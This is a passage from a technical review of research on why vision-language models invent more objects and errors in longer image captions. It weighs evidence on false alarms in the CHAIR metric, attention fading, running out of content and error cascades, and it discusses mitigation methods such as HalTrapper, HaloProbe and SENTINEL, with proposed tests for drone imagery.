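Other researchers argue that many of the apparent errors are correct details. Feng and colleagues scored LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images with CHAIR, checked the reported hallucinations by hand, and judged that more than 55% had been wrongly flagged. Some came from misread phrases, such as a seat for passengers counted as a passenger. Others were real objects missing from the reference captions, such as a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under an object. Both problems should affect detailed captions more.

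Feng and colleagues' 55% is hard to reconcile with Wang and Lai's check, which found only 9 false alarms among 431 reported hallucinations for the same model. The false alarms Wang and Lai describe were misread words, so most of those Feng and colleagues found may have come from missing labels. The examples in Feng and colleagues' paper use reference objects taken from human captions. If their check left out COCO's own object labels, it would have produced more false alarms than the usual version of CHAIR.

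Even with an overall false-alarm share of 55%, whether late mentions are more likely to be hallucinated depends on where the false alarms fall. Suppose CHAIR reported 8 hallucinations per 100 mentions in the first half of captions and 20 per 100 in the second half. If 55% of those reports were false alarms in each half, the true rates would be 3.6% and 9%, and late mentions would still be 2.5 times as likely to be hallucinated. But if 21% were false alarms in the first half and 69% in the second, the overall share would still be about 55%, and the true rate would be roughly 6.3% in both halves. Feng and colleagues do not report false alarms by position.

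Two results suggest that the rise is partly real. The human labels in M-HalDetect, which do not depend on COCO's object lists, also show more inaccurate text late in captions. InstructBLIP's increase between short and long prompts is too large for false alarms of this kind to explain. Even if 55% of the objects counted as invented in its detailed descriptions were false alarms, and none of those in its short captions were, its rate per object would still rise from 2.4% to about 12%.

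Feng and colleagues argue that models can include more detail without hallucinating more. In their method, the model writes several facts about the image in parallel, so that no fact influences another, then combines them into a caption. To avoid relying on incomplete labels, they score captions with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors. CLIP-Recall measures how well the caption's parts account for the image regions, and CLIP-Precision measures how well the image regions account for the caption's parts.

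In one setting of these scores, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's recall from 26.07 to 26.48 and its precision from 28.78 to 28.87, compared with ordinary decoding. For MiniGPT-4, recall rose from 26.20 to 27.08, while precision fell from 26.26 to 26.10. These results are consistent with the argument but support it only weakly, because the changes are small and CLIP-Precision does not measure the share of claims that are true. A wrong count or colour may lower a caption's score very little.

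The training results of Nguyen and colleagues are more persuasive. They rewarded InstructBLIP for mentioning objects that were present and for leaving out objects that were not. The share of invented objects fell from 25.8% to 6.8%, while coverage, the share of objects in the images that the captions named, fell only from 71.3% to 70.2%. The captions also became more concise, so they may have lost details other than objects, which coverage does not measure. At least for objects, more detail does not have to bring more hallucinations in these models, although it often does.

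### Attribute, spatial and count errors

For ordinary photographs, none of these studies reports separate rates of attribute, spatial and count errors by caption length or position. The prompt comparisons and the position curves of Zhou, Cui and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues cover only objects. M-HalDetect's "inaccurate" label includes other mistakes but doesn't separate them from invented objects, and HalDec-Bench's results by sentence position combine all error types.

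*DetailVerifyBench*, by Wang and colleagues, separates ten types of error but breaks them down by kind of image rather than by caption length. The main error types differ between the long poster captions and the shorter nature captions, but length may not be the reason, because posters and landscapes contain different things to describe.

The mix of errors would probably change with caption length even if a model's accuracy did not, because longer captions make different kinds of claims. A short caption may name a man, a dog and a bench. A longer one adds the colour of the bench, the man's clothes and the position of the dog. The table shows a hypothetical model with a fixed error rate for each type of claim.

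| Type | Error rate | Claims in short caption | Expected errors | Claims in long caption | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 5% | 3 | 0.15 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Attribute | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Spatial | 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.90 |

Object errors make up 38% of the errors in the short caption and 17% in the long one, although the model is equally accurate in both. To find out whether length affects accuracy, researchers would have to divide the number of errors of each type by the number of claims of that type.

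The LLaVA versions trained by Zhai and colleagues suggest that such a shift is realistic. Their 110-word captions contain about 12 words per object, and their 297-word captions about 16. The extra words may describe colours, positions and actions, which the object scores don't check, so the longest captions could have a higher overall error rate than the table suggests.

A different mix of error types might also explain why HalDec-Bench disagrees with the object studies. Models may describe the main objects' colours and actions in the second to fourth sentences and add doubtful objects later. Attribute errors, the most common type for many models in HalDec-Bench, would then peak early, and object errors would peak late. Saito and colleagues' data could show whether this happens, since annotators recorded each error's type and the position of each sentence is known. The roughly 14,000 incorrect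 sentences from VLMs should contain enough errors to compare the common types. DetailVerifyBench also records where each error is, but its nature photographs have only 69 errors, or about two for each combination of ten types and three parts of the caption.

Lee and colleagues have GPT-4o split a caption into individual claims and judge each one using the image and a reference caption, then report the share that is true. This share does not rise or fall with length alone, but GPT-4o may catch some types of error less reliably than others. Human-written captions scored 62.8%, compared with 52.3% for versions with inserted object errors, 51.9% for those with relation errors, and 60.9% for those with attribute errors. Unless the attribute versions contained far fewer errors, GPT-4o missed many of them. People would therefore have to check at least a sample of the attribute claims in both short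 and long captions.

Researchers could use LID's short and long captions to make a similar comparison for drone images. From its labels, they could find how many captions of each length contain position and count errors, but not where in the caption those errors fall.

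## Experiments on why longer captions contain more errors

Many studies find that claims late in a caption are wrong more often than earlier ones, so the number of claims can't be the only reason longer captions contain more errors. The four main explanations predict different results when researchers change the picture, the text or the model's attention.

| Explanation | How it would work | Prediction |
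|---|---|---|
| Accumulated uncertainty | Each word builds on the model's earlier words, so small deviations add up | Errors depend on how much the model has written |
| Fading attention | More text leaves less attention weight for the image | Invented objects get less image attention than real ones |
| Running out of content | The model keeps writing after it has named what it recognises | Errors come earlier when there is less left to describe |
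| Errors causing errors | A false statement becomes part of the input for later words | Removing an early error prevents later ones |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, a model might run out of things to describe, invent an object and then describe what is next to it.

### Changing the picture or the prompt

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the position of errors depends only on length. Their main analyses used 500 COCO images, but this test used 50 because people had to annotate the altered pictures again by hand. In one version, they cropped each picture to a central square covering about a third of its area. In the other, they left the picture unchanged, gave the model two sentences describing it and asked for other details.

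Both changes moved hallucinations to an earlier relative position in the caption. In one example, a street with a red car, the first hallucination came at word 58 of the ordinary caption, at word 32 after one change, and at word 33 after the other.

Errors appeared earlier in the captions of cropped pictures, when the model had written less text, which is evidence against accumulated uncertainty as the whole explanation. The result fits the idea that the model runs out of things to describe, since a cropped picture usually shows fewer things. LLaVA resizes every picture to the same size, so cropping also makes the remaining objects about 1.7 times as long in its input. That should make them easier to recognise, yet the errors still came earlier.

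However, cropping also cuts through objects and removes surroundings that help identify them, which could itself cause errors. The test measured where hallucinations occurred in the caption, but not how often. Their average position could move earlier because late hallucinations disappeared, even if early ones became no more common.

The result for the added sentences is harder to interpret. In a follow-up test, Zheng and colleagues supplied zero, one or two sentences and padded each prompt to four sentences. Hallucinations came earlier as they supplied more sentences. For a picture of a small boat on open water, the first hallucination moved from word 37 to word 34 and then to word 14.

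In that example, the two sentences supplied in the prompt are accurate, total 34 words, and appear to be the opening of the model's ordinary caption. If they count as part of the description, the model invents the bird at word 48, compared with word 37 for the invented people in the ordinary caption. The result fits the idea of running out of content, but it would also fit any explanation in which errors begin after a certain amount of description.

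### Coherence and completeness

Zheng and colleagues attribute their results to two demands on a long caption. It must be coherent, meaning consistent with the earlier text without repeating it, and complete, both in what it covers and as a piece of writing. These demands become hard to meet once the model has described the objects it recognises. Staying consistent draws its attention to parts of the picture it has already described, while avoiding repetition draws it elsewhere. The model then adds objects that would be plausible in such a scene but are absent from the picture.

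To test the part about coherence, the researchers recorded how much attention each object word gave to each part of the image. They compared these attention maps in pairs, using cosine similarity:

$$\operatorname{sim}(A_i,A_j)=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\lVert A_i\rVert\,\lVert A_j\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that attention for two words is spread over the image in the same proportions. Pairs of invented objects had more similar attention maps than pairs of real objects in the same caption. In the examples, attention for real objects centered on the objects themselves, while attention for invented ones was scattered.

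Some of this similarity could come from position. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so they are close together, whereas real ones are more spread out. If attention changes gradually as the caption gets longer, two late words will have similar attention maps whether or not their objects exist. Comparing pairs at matching positions would show how much of the difference remains.

The researchers used five different prompts to get descriptions of each image and checked whether the same invented objects recurred. Invented objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up about 30% of the total on average. This total counts an object once for every response that mentions it, so recurring objects carry more weight. For example, if five objects appeared once each and four appeared three times each, the objects that appeared once would make up 29% of the total but 56%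 of the distinct objects.

The recurrence suggests that the picture influences which objects a model invents, so they are not just random slips in a long text. But missing labels would produce the same pattern. If COCO's annotators overlooked a real cup, a model could correctly mention it in all five responses and be counted as hallucinating five times. Feng and colleagues disagree widely with Wang and Lai about how common such false alarms are, so checking the recurring objects by hand would be useful.

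### Fewer inventions at the same length

Zheng and colleagues used their explanation to design HalTrapper. This method uses two techniques to elicit the objects a model is likely to invent, then makes those objects less probable.

HalTrapper looks for possible hallucinations in two ways. The first is to let the model finish its caption and then make it continue with the words "There is also". Since the model has already described most of what it recognises, the next object it names is often not in the picture. HalTrapper then flags objects earlier in the caption whose attention maps are very similar to this object's. The second is to ask the model what might lie outside the frame in eight directions, and why. HalTrapper flags objects that the model places outside the frame more often than it uses them to describe the picture itself.

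The model then writes a new caption. At each step, HalTrapper computes the score of every possible next word twice, once with the ordinary input and once with the flagged objects added as text after the image. With the setting that the researchers used, the final score is

$$s(w)=2\,\ell(w)-\ell'(w)$$

where *ℓ* is the ordinary score and *ℓ′* is the score with the flagged objects. Suppose "bottle" scored 5 normally and 7 with the flagged objects, while "wall" scored 4 both times. The final scores would be 3 for "bottle" and 4 for "wall", so the model would now prefer "wall".

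The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO when it always picked the highest-scoring word.

| Measure | Ordinary | HalTrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (CHAIRs) | 52.2% | 41.6% |
| Invented share of object mentions (CHAIRi) | 14.6% | 11.9% |
| Coverage | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Words per caption | 100.8 | 100.0 |

HalTrapper reduced the share of captions with an invented object by a fifth, with almost no change in length or coverage, so length alone does not determine how many objects a model invents. But the result is weak evidence for the explanation based on coherence and completeness, because making likely inventions less probable should reduce errors regardless of why those inventions were likely.

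Zheng and colleagues also point out that the hallucinations HalTrapper detects have nearly the same distribution of positions in a caption as hallucinations in general. Any detector that worked equally well throughout a caption would produce this match, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The AUROC detection scores are more informative.

| Clue to an invented object | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL-Chat |
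|---|---|---|---|
| Late position | 70.7% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Share of attention on the image | 44.9% | 64.3% | 57.3% |
| Similarity to the "There is also" object | 82.3% | 76.6% | 76.2% |
| Imagined outside the frame | 77.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |

For all three models, similarity to the extra object was a better clue than position to whether an object was invented, so invented objects probably don't resemble each other just because they appear late in the caption. The imagination test worked well for two models but was a worse clue than position for MiniGPT-4. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to MiniGPT-4's limited ability to follow instructions.

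HalTrapper's gains were smaller for newer models. On AMBER, it lowered the share of captions with an error from 50.3% to 46.1% for Qwen2-VL and from 37.5% to 32.7% for Janus Pro, compared with 47.9% to 36.3% for LLaVA-1.5. The method also targets only objects. When GPT-4o rated the accuracy of LLaVA's captions of 50 images from 1 to 10, including colours, counts and positions, the average rose only from 6.06 to 6.12.

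### Whether attention to the image fades

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual evidence for one explanation of invented objects is misleading. Many researchers have assumed that a model invents objects when it pays too little attention to the image and relies on familiar wording instead. The HaloProbe team measured how much attention LLaVA-1.5 gave to the image when it wrote object words, using about 5,000 COCO samples and averaging over the model's middle layers.

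Overall, real objects received more image attention than invented ones. But when compared at the same position in the caption, invented objects usually received as much attention as real ones, or more. Both results can be true because attention falls as the caption goes on for every kind of object, and invented objects tend to come late.

The table illustrates this reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, with invented numbers.

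| | Real objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Attention early in the caption | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention late in the caption | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Share of mentions that come early | 80% | 20% |
| Average attention | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The average for real objects is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. For invented objects it is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16. Invented objects get more attention at both positions, but their average is lower because most of them come late, when attention is low for both kinds of object.

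Repetition also distorts the comparison between real and invented objects. A model pays more attention to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats it. Captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones, which lowers the average attention for real objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared. This suggests that invented objects get about as much attention as real ones, not more.

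This rules out a simple version of the fading-attention explanation, in which the invented objects at a given point in the caption are the ones that got the least attention. Falling attention could still make every late word less reliable. Attention falls as hallucinations become more common, but this is weak evidence of a causal link because so many other things change along a caption.

Experiments that change the attention weights test the role of attention more directly. In tests by Zohrabi and colleagues, PAI, a method that strengthens attention to the image, cut the share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object from 51.6% to 34.5%. This suggests that attention affects hallucination.

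However, changing the weights can damage the text. In a separate test on 500 captions, an attention intervention raised the share of repeated word pairs from 16.5% to 26.0% and more than doubled the average length of the longest repeated passage. One caption of a pan of food kept repeating "rice pilaf with rice". A caption that repeats itself has less room for new objects, real or invented. Zheng and colleagues also found repetition in PAI's captions, which GPT-4o rated as less detailed than ordinary ones (5.47 versus 6.18 out of 10).

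Repetition probably doesn't explain PAI's whole effect, because the F1 score for objects, which also rewards coverage, rose slightly from 75.1% to 76.0%. To connect the effect to caption length, researchers would have to show that PAI prevents more hallucinations per object mentioned late in a caption than early.

Where attention goes seems to matter more than its total amount. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a detector, HaloProbe, on attention from each of LLaVA's 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that compute attention weights), along with word probabilities, position and repetition. Its AUROC was 93.5%, compared with 82.8% without the attention data and 81.7% with position and repetition alone. Its accuracy was 90.0% on ordinary captions but 62.3% on a test of objects that break the usual pattern, with invented objects appearing early and real ones late.

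HaloProbe can also improve captions without changing the model's attention. LLaVA generated five possible 20-token continuations at a time, and HaloProbe selected the best one, until the caption was finished. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.0% with ordinary beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, to 25.2%. F1 rose from 74.6% to 76.1%. CHAIR was used both to label the training data and to score the results, so HaloProbe may have learned some of CHAIR's mistakes. Still, the size of the drop suggests that LLaVA can often produce an accurate continuation late in a caption, even when its usual choice is wrong.

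### Removing an early error

Choosing a continuation without an error may also prevent later errors, because the text that follows no longer builds on a false statement. Peng and colleagues tested this by intervening only in the second sentence of LLaVA's captions. They had the model write five candidates for that sentence, checked the objects in each with an object detector, and chose one without invented objects. The model then finished the caption as usual.

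Later sentences contained fewer invented objects and more real ones than they did in ordinary captions. Intervening only in the third sentence had a similar effect. This is the best evidence in these experiments that early errors lead to later ones, because the intervention changed only the text before the later sentences.

The replacement sentence may differ in other ways, though. A sentence without invented objects might also name fewer real ones, leaving the model more to describe. The model would then run out of content later, which could explain why the later sentences contained more real objects. A cleaner test would delete only the invented object from the sentence. Researchers could also insert a false object into an accurate sentence and see whether later errors increase.

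Peng and colleagues then applied the same check to every sentence. On Object HalBench, a test based on COCO, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the check removes errors from each sentence directly. The check also slowed captioning, mainly because the model had to write many candidates.

To avoid that drawback, the researchers developed SENTINEL, which trains the model to be more likely to write accurate sentences. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and SENTINEL checks the objects in them with two detectors, ignoring any on which the detectors disagree. It pairs a sentence without invented objects with one that contains them, then adds the accurate sentence to the caption and repeats the process. Training LLaVA on about 8,600 such pairs raised the probability it assigned to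 the accurate sentences and lowered the probability of the others.

The researchers also varied the text that came before each pair:

| Earlier text in the training data | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|
| No SENTINEL training | 52.7% |
| Sentences without invented objects | 4.3% |
| The model's usual sentences | 8.6% |
| Sentences with invented objects | 14.3% |

Training with accurate earlier text gave the best results, which Peng and colleagues take as support for intervening at the first error. But training with inaccurate earlier text achieved about four fifths of that improvement, so most of the gain seems to come from learning to prefer accurate sentences in general rather than from keeping the earlier text free of errors.

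These percentages also don't show how many real objects the trained models mention, so some of the improvement could come from more cautious captions. The training helped with more than objects, since F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose for all six types of hallucination the researchers tested. Using SENTINEL on drone images would be harder, because detectors often miss small objects and could teach the model to avoid mentioning objects that are present.

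### Training models to write shorter captions

If long captions cause errors, training a model to write less should reduce them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that differed only in their training data. One model in each pair learned from a public dataset, and the other from a version selected and edited by DatologyAI, the data-curation company that ran the study. The curated data led to shorter answers.

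To separate accuracy from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a correct answer depends on several factors at once:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{correct})=b_0+c\,D+f(\text{length})+\text{benchmark}+\text{model size}$$

*D* is 1 for the models with curated data and 0 for the others, and *f* is a flexible curve. At equal length, the models with curated data were right 17.6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 21.8). Without controlling for length, the difference was 17.1 points.

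This regression provides little evidence about long captions, because it combines 18 benchmarks that mostly ask for short answers, and the models averaged only about 39 and 62 tokens per answer. It shows that better training data can make a model both briefer and more accurate, but not that the brevity caused the accuracy.

A separate comparison of two models with about two billion parameters covers detailed captions. An automatic judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each caption into claims and checked them against three reference captions. The judge had no access to the images, so it could mark a correct claim as an error if the references omitted that detail.

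| Measure | Curated data | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per caption | 993 | 2,449 |
| Hallucinated mentions per caption | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Claims that the references supported | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Coverage on a separate test | 63.0% | 62.4% |

The shorter captions contained 19% fewer hallucinations and covered slightly more. To explain the difference, Leavitt and colleagues treated the number of hallucinations as length *n* times the rate per character *r*, and split the change into two parts:

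$$\Delta H=(n_C-n_P)\,r_P+n_C\,(r_C-r_P)$$

*C* stands for curated and *P* for public data. The first part, the effect of writing less, is −1.46 hallucinations per caption. The second, the effect of the different error rate, is +0.99. The researchers conclude that the model improved by writing less and describe the two error rates per character as similar. But by their figures, the shorter captions contain 2.0 hallucinations per 1,000 characters and the longer ones contain 1.0.

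The rate doubles because the shorter captions pack more claims into each line, not because their claims are less accurate. If the hallucinated mentions are the claims that the judge marked as unsupported, the shares of supported claims imply about 11.9 checkable claims per short caption and 13.2 per long one. The short captions were 59% shorter but made only about 10% fewer claims. Repeating the calculation with claims instead of characters gives a different answer:

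| Unit of length | Effect of writing less | Effect of the error rate | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | −1.46 | +0.99 | −0.47 |
| Claims | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.47 |

Measured in claims, a little over half of the improvement comes from making fewer claims, and the rest comes from a slightly lower error rate. These figures are rough because the average of the captions' percentages may not equal the percentage for all claims together.

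The same issue affects comparisons between models. Leavitt and colleagues also scored captions by 14 models with a simple method that counts caption words missing from the references as hallucinations. Under this method, hallucination rates rose with caption length (a rank correlation of 0.94), but with the judge the correlation was close to zero. Qwen3.5-4B wrote about seven times as many characters per caption as InternVL3.5-4B but made only 1.35 times as many claims, partly because it included its reasoning in the captions.

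These results suggest that writing more text is not enough by itself to make a model less accurate. The longer captions in the matched pair had about two and a half times as much text as the shorter ones, but their rate of unsupported claims was only 1.8 percentage points higher (18.5% compared with 16.7%). However, the models had different training data, so this comparison doesn't directly test what happens when one model keeps writing.

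### What running out of content would mean for aerial images

Most of these experiments study invented objects in everyday photographs, and none used drone or satellite images. The most direct tests of what causes the errors used LLaVA-1.5 and other open models from 2023. Newer models may stop sooner. GPT-5's captions in HalDec-Bench are short, and a model that stops once it has described what it recognises would not run out of things to describe.

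If running out of content does cause errors, long captions of sparse aerial images should be especially prone to them. A top-down picture of one boat on open water offers little to describe beyond the boat and the water, so the model should invent objects earlier in the caption than it would for a harbour photographed from the same height. This prediction is untested.

Under this explanation, errors depend on how much the model can recognise and describe, not on how many objects the image contains. A crowded aerial image might therefore not lead to many fewer errors. VisDrone images often contain dozens of objects, but many belong to the same few classes and are too small to recognise. Forty cars give a model only one kind of object to name, and it may not be able to tell their colours or types apart.

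LID could provide a first check because it records the positions of hallucinated words. Researchers could group its images by how many kinds of object are clearly visible and compare where the first errors occur in the captions. They would have to compare images taken from similar heights, since otherwise object size might also differ between the groups.

Repeating the cropping test on top-down images would be less useful, because cropping removes content but also enlarges what is left. Errors caused by small objects might become rarer, while errors caused by a lack of content might appear earlier in the caption. Editing out some of the vehicles would avoid this problem, because the others would stay the same size. If the model then invented objects earlier in a caption of the same length, that would be good evidence that it had run out of things to describe.
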